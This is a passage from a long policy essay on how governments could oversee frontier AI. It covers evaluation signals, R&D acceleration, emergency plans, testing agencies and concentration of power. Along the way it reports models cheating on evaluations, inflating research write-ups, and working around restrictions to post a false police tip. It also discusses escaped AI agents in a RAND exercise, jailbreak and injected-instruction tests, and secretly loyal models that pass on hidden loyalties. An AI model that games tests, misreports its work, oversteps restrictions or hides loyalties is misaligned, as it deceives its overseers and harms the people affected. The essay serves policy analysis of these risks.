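Supporters of oversight expect months of warning, which would be enough because testing a model takes weeks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected ordinary regulation to be far too slow, so he wanted the government to take charge a couple of years ahead. MIRI's researchers want to stop early because people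 might never recover from the first serious failure. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change. Most of the disagreement is about how much warning governments will get, which has to be forecast, although governments can measure how long they take to respond.

### The length of tasks

The best-known signal is METR's "time horizon". METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It then estimates the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. METR's tasks are self-contained and computers can score them, unlike most office work, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may still fail at other two-hour jobs.

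The longest horizon in METR's published data belongs to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives it as 17.4 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A legislator who wanted to use this number as a trigger would have to choose a success rate. At 80 per cent success, Mythos Preview's horizon is only 3.1 hours. At METR's estimated rate of growth, a rule based on 80 per cent success would take effect about ten months later than one based on 50 per cent for the same task length.

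Cheating by models can also make the measurements unreliable. In June, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of its figures robust. The higher figure is about 24 times the lower, a bigger difference than 18 months of normal growth in task lengths would produce.

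In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and warned that these abilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse when a task needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

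Even specialists have trouble keeping up with AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher noted that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had nearly reached 20 hours by April of that year. The researcher's own forecasts for software seemed much too conservative within about a month.

### AI's share of AI research

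Task length matters mostly as a clue to whether AI can improve itself. The share of AI research that AI already does is a more direct signal, but it depends on what counts as research. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's claim that humans make only a single-digit percentage of its directional decisions. That could mean that Claude runs the laboratory, or that it makes thousands of small choices while people make the few important ones.

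Measuring how fast a laboratory improves its models avoids this problem. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times.

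Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That is a legitimate worry, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

A small pilot trial by METR found a similar figure for individual researchers. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Claude models, assigned at random. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial covered only one task, which was easy to score.

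Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a harder test in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from its basic data. Each had no internet access and 3,000 hours of chip time, equal to one chip running for about four months. The models had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch then compared their results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model learns from its own mistakes.

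On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for this and excluded gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Sol also seemed to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's technique did not help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made weak or borrowed methods look new and effective. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better, but still fell short of the human method.

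The test was demanding, because Epoch compared the models with a human success that most human researchers with the same budget might also have failed to match. It also covered only one task. But it shows why officials can't rely on AI systems' own reports of their progress.

METR's and Epoch's findings are compatible. Suppose engineering is half the work in a research project, and AI cuts the time it takes to almost nothing. The project then runs about twice as fast, even though people still supply all the ideas. It can't run much faster until AI also takes over part of the other half, which includes choosing questions and judging results. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over nine-tenths of the work. A doubling is therefore a serious warning, but the more important sign would be AI succeeding at the open-ended work it still does badly.

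### Compute and incidents

Compute is easier to count because it comes in chips and buildings. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months and that 72 per cent of global compute since 2022 had gone to the United States. A tax inspector could check figures like these. But they don't show what the chips are doing, and the most important change may not appear in them. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so a government that watched only compute would not have noticed it.

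Chip design may deserve separate attention. Economists have built a model in which automating one task in chip design affects growth as much as automating five in software, according to the newsletter Import AI. They suggested that tracking the automation of AI research might be as important as tracking ordinary economic indicators.

Incidents show what models do outside tests, but they can be reported late. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller and older models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic published its account on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which also covered actions on other real websites, some run by government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false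 tip* (2026) reported on the Philadelphia case, in which the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam, and to the police it would have looked like any other junk message. Only Anthropic could connect it with what its models had done on other websites, and Anthropic took two months to find it and tell the police. At METR's estimated rate, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete grows by about 40 per cent in that time. The state reporting laws would probably not have shortened the delay, because they cover much more serious harm. The early-warning system that Emil Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force could help if it covers near misses.

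Information from inside the laboratories has also been slow to reach the public. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that in the private version, the company thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the July date it assessed.

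### What 18 months of delay means

A measure that doubles every *D* days grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) in *T* days. If task lengths double every four months and a legislature passes a rule that takes effect after 18 months, as most of the SAFE AI Act does, task lengths will double four and a half times, growing about 23-fold, before the rule applies.

According to Metavert, METR's current estimate of the doubling time is 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158. That implies growth of about 19-fold. The British government's figures imply nearly sixtyfold growth, but that result relies on only two measurements, whereas METR's estimate uses all the leading models since 2023.

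| Doubling time | Growth during a 30-day review | Growth before an 18-month rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| 158 days (METR's slow end) | 14% | 11-fold |
| 129 days (METR's estimate) | 17% | 19-fold |
| 4 months (the example) | 19% | 23-fold |
| 104 days (METR's fast end) | 22% | 39-fold |
| 65 days (twice METR's rate) | 38% | 360-fold |

The last row shows what would happen if the acceleration METR found at Anthropic also doubled the growth rate of task lengths, which nobody has shown. At the central estimate, a rule written for models that can do about two days' work would end up applying to models that can do about eight weeks' work.

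The table also supports part of the case for oversight. A 30-day review is short enough that models improve only modestly while it lasts. Nearly all the delay comes from creating the authority to act, so a government that already had that authority could act quickly enough to be useful. Aschenbrenner's objection that regulation is too slow applies much more to laws that have yet to be passed than to existing regulators.

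### What happened in the exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how officials might respond after a warning. Rich Girven of RAND describes 52 runs of nine crisis scenarios within about a year, involving policymakers, researchers and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which AI agents escape control. Analysts and current and former officials played the president's senior security advisers for two hours.

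The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

The players struggled most to determine who had attacked. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a move against Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both. They also didn't know which systems they could shut down separately, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or how much economic damage their own emergency measures would cause. In the second half, they had to guess the AI's goals because it didn't communicate.

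They did find steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of essential services and isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they lacked a plan for finding, tracking and switching off affected systems. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far.

These exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is, since RAND wrote the scenario and deliberately withheld the attacker's identity. They are more useful for showing what officials don't know, and some of those gaps, such as the lack of a list of what to disconnect, are easy to fill. A more ordinary crisis might be just as difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise the institute ran in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory,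 followed by signs of foreign interference.

### Plans that mention AI

Governments have begun to include AI in their emergency planning, but mostly in general terms. In June 2024 American agencies held their first exercise on an AI incident, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia taking part. It dealt with attacks on AI systems, which participants told Axios would need a different response from an ordinary hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to add AI to their existing plans for cyber incidents.

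China's national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI security among the risks officials should prepare for. Britain classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term pressure rather than a sudden emergency. Its 2025 National Risk Register sets out worst-case scenarios for a pandemic and a national power failure but has none for a loss of control over AI. British ministers could use a general law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, to make sweeping emergency regulations. These lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days even with approval.

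Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, note that recent legal texts, including California's SB 53, address loss of control by name. However, requiring companies to report a loss of control does not establish how to end one. Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little work on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, and proposed a framework for containing the system, neutralising the threat and making infrastructure more resilient. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also recommend preventive measures, such as better protection for model weights and a stronger safety culture at developers.

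### A usable plan

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) suggested borrowing from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. For AI, that could mean a three-stage plan. The time limits below follow the July FRONTIER Act and the British emergency law where they offer a precedent.

| | Alert | Restriction | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
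| Who declares it | The head of the government's testing body | A named minister or cabinet secretary | The president or prime minister |
| On what evidence | One credible report, or a measure that passes a published level | Government testers reproduce the danger, or the developer confirms that it has lost control | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control, or AI is attacking essential services |
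| With what powers | Demand records and access to the model, and warn other agencies | Suspend a model's use or training, and isolate affected data centres | Direct cloud and network companies, and disconnect infrastructure on a prepared list |
| For how long | 14 days | 45 days, with written reasons and a fast court hearing | 7 days, or up to 30 if the legislature approves |

Actions that would do more harm if mistaken should require stronger evidence. An alert inconveniences one company for two weeks, so a single report should be enough to justify it. Disconnecting a power company's computers could kill people, so it should require much stronger proof.

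In June 2026, American officials had no equivalent of the first stage, and they went from a private tip to a worldwide shutdown of Fable 5 in about a day. Rasser blames the lack of a trusted process for checking such a claim and choosing a proportionate remedy. He wants Congress to create a review agency with its own emergency powers, and argues that without one, a company can dictate government action through unverified claims. Under the plan above, officials could have declared an alert based on Amazon's tip, tested the jailbreak themselves and suspended the model only if it worked.

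The emergency stage needs different powers because an order to the developer can't stop copies already running on other companies' computers. Only those companies can switch the copies off, so officials would already need contacts at cloud providers and network operators and legal authority over them. They would also need to decide in advance what to tell other governments if no one yet knows who is responsible.

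### What would settle the disagreement

People who expect a jump and people who expect gradual change are reading the same evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) made a simple extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic and concluded that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away, though he accepted that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch tried six models on its own office tasks, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, and that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

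Repeating Epoch's invention test would help to decide between them. Each new generation of models would have to be tested on a human discovery it had not read about, and people would have to check the results. If models regularly matched such discoveries, governments should expect much less warning, because AI would be doing the part of research that still limits the speed of progress. If they kept failing while engineering became almost instant, the acceleration should level off. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so evidence either way could arrive by late 2027. That evidence would be far more convincing if several developers gave outsiders the access Anthropic gave METR, and redacted less.

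Governments could measure their own response time much sooner. A testing body could arrange with a developer to stage a harmless incident without warning the company's monitoring staff or the agencies that should receive a report of it. The organisers would then count the days until the report reached an official with the power to act.

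## Could public bodies do the work competently?

Officials who respond in time can still do the work badly. The proposals for AI involve three jobs, and officials may do some better than others because each needs different skills. Building frontier AI takes enormous numbers of chips and a few hundred researchers whom every laboratory wants to hire. Judging it takes a much smaller team of good testers, plus access to models that others own. Using it in public services takes people who can buy software sensibly, reorganise an office around it and correct mistakes. A state that owned the laboratories would have to do all three. Oversight and pacing depend mainly on judging, while the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor want depends on hospitals and power grid operators using AI well.

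### Judging frontier models

CAISI, which the Trump administration has given a longer name, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified tests for AI abilities that threaten national security. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the science ministry, does similar work. The figures below come mostly from the Washington think tank IFP, from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and from AISI itself.

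| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $15 million in 2026, a third of it a loan | £66 million, or about $89 million |
| Staff | Less than a third as many as AISI | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| Pay | The ordinary scale stops at about $195,000; special routes go higher | Below the private sector; research posts advertised at up to about £145,000 |
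| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Duty on others to follow its advice | None | None |

CAISI's whole budget would pay for only 43 technical employees and leave nothing for compute, based on IFP's estimate that each costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. IFP estimates that everything the administration has asked CAISI to do would cost $84 million a year, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter, but the White House requested only $27 million for 2027. Even $84 million may be too low, because IFP assumes that a test can run for many years before it needs major changes. By April 2026, METR's tasks had become too short to measure the best models reliably.

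Low pay alone doesn't explain CAISI's size. AISI also pays less than the private sector, yet *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government. AISI had more money than CAISI and, until recently, dependable access to unreleased models, which a good researcher outside the laboratories can't easily get elsewhere.

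Both bodies have published useful results. The AI Security Institute, for example, found that two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Officials can use this gap to estimate how long they have between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and anyone being able to download a model that has it.

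CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions testers had planted in their tasks. With a common jailbreak, that model also complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI could run these tests without permission because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The results also suited the US government, which wanted other countries to buy American AI.

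Independence is harder to maintain when findings about American models are unwelcome. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised the matter with two White House officials that month. Transformer also reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the June shutdown, but that its work had little influence on the decision, which people close to the president fought over. American testers had the skill to assess the models, but the officials making the decision were free to ignore them.

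CAISI's leadership has been just as unsettled. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) found in November that the centre still had no permanent head. Its officials had begun reporting informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would move there because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

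This could bring CAISI more prominence and money, as some people think, but it could also lead politicians to soften its findings, as critics fear. Having testers close to the president would help in a crisis like June's, but people who report to the officials negotiating with a company will find it hard to publish a result that spoils the deal. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would establish CAISI in law. The bill would not require anyone to act on CAISI's findings, but according to Transformer it would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and make the center harder to abolish.

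AISI has had more influence than CAISI without having more legal power. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. The law firm Wiggin reports that when British ministers warned businesses about cyberattacks in April, they relied on AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

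But AISI's access to models depends on foreign companies and a foreign government. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described September reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' latest models. In October the White House reversed a decision to block British testing, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Later that month Britain promised AISI another £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the current rate (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The money will pay for more testers, but it can't get them access to models that Washington or a developer withholds.

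### Building frontier models

Companies built all the leading models of 2026, so evidence on whether a state could build one must come from other technologies. Supporters of state projects usually cite the atomic bomb and the covid vaccines, but Britain's attempt to computerise its health service went less well.

| | Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21 | NHS National Programme for IT, 2002–11 |
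|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $2 billion, or $35 billion at today's prices | About $18 billion by late 2020 | About £10 billion |
| Staff | More than 125,000 at the peak, most of them working for contractors | Drug companies' own scientists, with a small government office | Four main IT contractors under a central agency |
| Management | One general, Leslie Groves, with first call on materials | A former drug executive and a general | National contracts that gave hospitals little say |
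| Result | A tested bomb within three years of Groves taking over | A vaccine authorised in seven months | Ministers dismantled it without the national patient record they had wanted |

Both successes funded several approaches at once. Groves didn't know which method of making bomb material would work, so he paid for several. Warp Speed backed six vaccines and paid for factories before the trials had finished. Both also relied heavily on companies that already knew how to build things, such as the chemical firm DuPont, which built the plutonium plant, so civil servants didn't have to learn a new industry from scratch.

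The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for a state AI project because it had no private industry to catch up with, and its physicists couldn't earn ten times as much by working for a rival. A state AI project would start behind companies whose expected spending for 2025 alone was more than eight times the Manhattan Project's total cost. The Manhattan Project also had a clear end point, a working bomb. A frontier model is out of date within months, so a government would have to keep building successful new ones indefinitely.

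Warp Speed is also a poor guide. Public money got drug companies to build factories for vaccines that might fail, which they would not have done otherwise. AI companies are already building about as fast as they can get chips and electricity. Vaccine makers could also compare infections among people who received the vaccine and people who received a placebo, but no trial shows nearly as clearly that an AI model is safe. Warp Speed is a better precedent for work that AI companies neglect. For example, a government could promise to buy from whoever first makes secure chips or tools for defending hospitals.

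The health-service programme failed largely because it tried to impose the same systems on hospitals that worked in different ways. This is a serious warning about governments using AI, but it is little evidence of whether they could build it, because training a model doesn't require thousands of doctors to change their habits. Even Warp Speed was slow to get its vaccines to people. American officials had promised 20 million vaccinations by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million people had received a dose by then.

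Together, these cases support having the state set a clear goal and pay skilled firms to reach it, which is close to the partnership Harris and Harris proposed. They give much less support to a public laboratory that has to compete with those firms for staff.

### Keeping the weights safe

Security is the best reason for the state to be involved in building AI. In 2024 researchers at RAND, led by Sella Nevo, defined five security levels for model weights by the attackers each should stop. The lowest should stop an amateur with about $1,000 and a few days. The next three are meant to stop, in order, a professional hacker, a criminal gang or disloyal employee, and an ordinary operation by a capable intelligence service. The highest should stop a state that makes one theft a top priority and commits perhaps 1,000 specialists and $1 billion to it.

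As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, RAND found that stopping well-resourced states may be impossible without government help. A company can buy good locks and hire good engineers, but it can't intercept a foreign agency's messages to learn that one of its researchers is a spy. It also lacks a government's powers to investigate job applicants' backgrounds or trace tampered hardware through foreign suppliers.

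But a state project would attract the same thieves, and governments have a mixed record of stopping them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy. In 2015 the American government disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel records on about 22 million people, including background checks for security clearances. In 2017 criminals and foreign states used hacking tools leaked from the National Security Agency, and one of the attacks disrupted British hospitals.

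Putting everything in one place still has an advantage. Suppose a foreign agency needs to steal from only one of five laboratories and has a 10 per cent chance at each. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A single project could therefore be four times as likely to be robbed as any one company without leaving the country worse off. But the agency would then concentrate all its people on that project, and one successful theft might yield every important method. Helping several companies protect their own model weights would spread that risk.

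### Using AI in government

Even a government that builds no AI models will have to use them. Lizka Vaintrob of the research group Forethought argued in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that the American government was adopting AI too slowly. Officials who fall far behind the companies they oversee in adopting AI will understand it less well and work more slowly than those companies. A crisis might then push officials to install AI systems without proper checks.

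Suppose an agency starts by reading every safety report that companies file. The companies use AI to write and test, so the number of reports they file doubles each year. The agency hires slowly, so it can read only 10 per cent more each year. After four years it is reading about 9 per cent of the reports.

Bullock and colleagues think this threatens freedom as well as efficiency. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who think liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state that dominates society and a state too weak to govern it. If private groups with advanced AI became much more capable than government agencies, people would stop looking to the government to enforce rules or settle disputes, and the state could become too weak to stay in the corridor.

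The argument is right about the direction, but the damage to routine supervision is somewhat exaggerated. An inspector can read a random sample of reports instead of all of them. If companies hide something in one report in 20, a sample of 60 will include at least one of the bad ones about 95 per cent of the time, however many reports are filed. Sampling is much less useful for rare events, such as one agent among thousands copying itself to an outside server. Officials probably need AI to search for those.

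American agencies differ widely in how quickly they get AI. Dille (2026) reports in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* that the Energy Department is already deploying agents across its national laboratories. But the cybersecurity agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP. Purchasing delays matter more for AI than for most software. If an agency takes a year to approve a model, and the length of tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every 129 days, as METR estimates, the best models will by then handle tasks about seven times as long as the approved one can.

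Buying AI faster won't help if officials use it for the wrong tasks. Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 750 management consultants. Those with AI completed 12 per cent more tasks, and the quality of their work was over 40 per cent higher. But on tasks beyond the model's abilities, they did worse than consultants without it. An agency needs staff who can tell which tasks a model can do well, and it has to keep checking because those tasks change with each new model.

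Adoption also makes governments dependent on suppliers. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, any ministry abroad that had built a service on it would have lost that service within hours, because of an order from another country's commerce secretary. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliance on imported hardware and foreign cloud companies limits what a government can do. Governments could sensibly keep a downloadable model ready on their own servers. AISI's comparison suggests that switching to it would set a government back by only 4 to 7 months, at least for cybersecurity. But the two models in that comparison are Chinese, so someone would have to check them for hidden weaknesses first. Testing bodies have a particular reason to use several suppliers, since they shouldn't rely on a company's model to judge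 that company.

The other danger is a decision that nobody can effectively challenge. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had claimed too much in benefits by spreading each claimant's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits. The government then left it to claimants to prove the figure wrong, often with payslips from years before. It unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

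Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so a claimant could at least work out what the scheme had done. A modern model would probably have detected the mistake, but its reasoning can be much harder to reconstruct, and an official who has seen it get thousands of cases right will be reluctant to overrule it. Prabhakar and colleagues want the responsible institution to say who reviews a model's output and who can override it, and to give the affected person a clear explanation and a way to challenge the result. One workable rule would let a system approve claims by itself but send every refusal to a person, who would have to justify it. That would give up some of the savings from automation, mostly in the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

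### What governments can do now

Governments can judge frontier models now, and AISI does it well. A properly funded CAISI would cost about 0.03 per cent of what the big cloud companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Both bodies' main weakness is legal. Legislators could give testers a right to examine models before release, a director whom the White House can't dismiss after four days, and a duty to publish whatever is safe to publish. But better laws would not help if models learned to behave well only when they recognised a test.

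Governments can also use AI now for work that staff can check and undo, such as searching documents or finding flaws in their own software. They are not ready to let it refuse benefits or impose penalties. Quicker purchasing won't change that, because they would also need staff with the time and authority to reverse its decisions.

The evidence doesn't support a government building frontier models on its own. That could change if AI took over most of the research, so that a public laboratory needed far fewer people with scarce skills, or if a market crash made good researchers and chips available. Until then, a government that wanted its own frontier model would have to hire an existing developer to build it, and would need good testers to check that it got what it paid for.

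## Is concentrated power safer with companies or with the state?

A company or government that managed very capable AI without mistakes could still use it to escape everyone else's control. People who mainly fear companies tend to want the state in charge, while those who mainly fear the state tend to want development left to several private developers.

One reason to fear leaving concentrated power with companies is how rich they could become. If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, its owners could earn trillions of dollars and reinvest them. Suppose one company produces 1 per cent of a country's output and grows by 50 per cent a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent. After a little over 12 years it would produce half of the country's output, perhaps without breaking any law. The East India Company is a partial precedent. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers,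 by common estimates twice as many as the British army. Parliament had begun to regulate it in 1773, when it needed a rescue loan, but a company with a monopoly on superhuman AI probably wouldn't need one.

One reason to fear concentrated power in the state is that AI could replace the people who can now refuse a ruler's orders. A ruler who gives an unlawful order needs soldiers and officials to carry it out and taxpayers to fund it, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. A government that used obedient AI to run its weapons, police files and offices would not need anyone's cooperation.

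For now, governments are more powerful than AI companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced two of the world's best models offline within a day. A state also already has an army, police and prisons, which a company would have to build, buy or hack. However, voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Which is safer therefore depends on whether elections and courts would still work once rulers no longer needed people.

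### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways AI could help a small group, or even one person, take over a country. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

The most visible danger is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. For example, a president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey his orders. The designers might train the robots to follow both the president and the law, but never settle what the robots should do when the two conflict. A foreign crisis might then lead the army to deploy them before anyone has tested them properly. If the president later gave an illegal order, and his own AI wrote a legal argument to convince the robots, they could obey. This could happen even if nobody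 was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. It also wouldn't require automating the whole army, because small forces can win if everyone else stays out of the way. In 1967, 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty. Secretly building one into a leading model would be hard today because many people work on its training. Once AI does that work, a chief executive could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, which defence contractors would eventually use to design weapons. The executive would not need his own army, because his customers' armed forces would be using those weapons.

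Exclusive access is the third danger. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips for about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-level AI workers. Executives or officials who kept the best AI systems to themselves could use them to find legal loopholes, plan election campaigns, hack military networks or develop weapons, without relying on staff who might disclose the work. Their lead could also grow quickly. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates.

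The dangers reinforce each other. An executive with openly loyal AI can use it to create hidden loyalties, and secretly loyal AI can give everyone else slightly worse advice. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try this. They also assume that armies will hand weapons to fully autonomous systems, which generals have good reasons to resist. But the argument does not depend on AI being hard to control, because someone planning a coup needs AI that obeys. Better methods for making AI obey could therefore increase the danger of a coup while reducing the danger of AI acting on its own.

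### How people could lose influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human workers. It suggests that the need for workers may matter more than the votes, but is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

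Suppose a government automates its offices because AI is cheaper and faster, and its army because rival states are doing the same. Crime falls and services improve. But a government that recruits its police and soldiers from the population can't mistreat people too badly, and this limit weakens as machines replace the recruits. Ministers start asking AI what laws to pass, how to word them and eventually what the existing ones mean. Citizens need AI to understand the law. Elections continue but have less and less effect on how the country is run. The government may also come to depend on taxes from AI companies instead of workers, as some states depend on oil revenue.

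Kulveit and colleagues doubt that society can rely on one institution to correct another. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them, they regain an income but depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Moving power from companies to government can therefore solve an economic problem but create a political one. Among other remedies, they suggest tracking how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because countries that gave up the economic benefits would fall behind, and they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping people's gradual loss of influence to AI.

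Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback loops that make things worse and leaves out people organising to resist as they lose influence. Jedlička expects major social conflict before the technology arrives, because people will act on what they think is coming. The campaigns against data centres give the objection some support. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but thought that competition would defeat those who held out and that AI surveillance could break up protests early. Both could be right at different times. A strike works while employers still need the strikers, so resistance has its best chance early, when the danger is hardest to prove.

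### Too little state and too much

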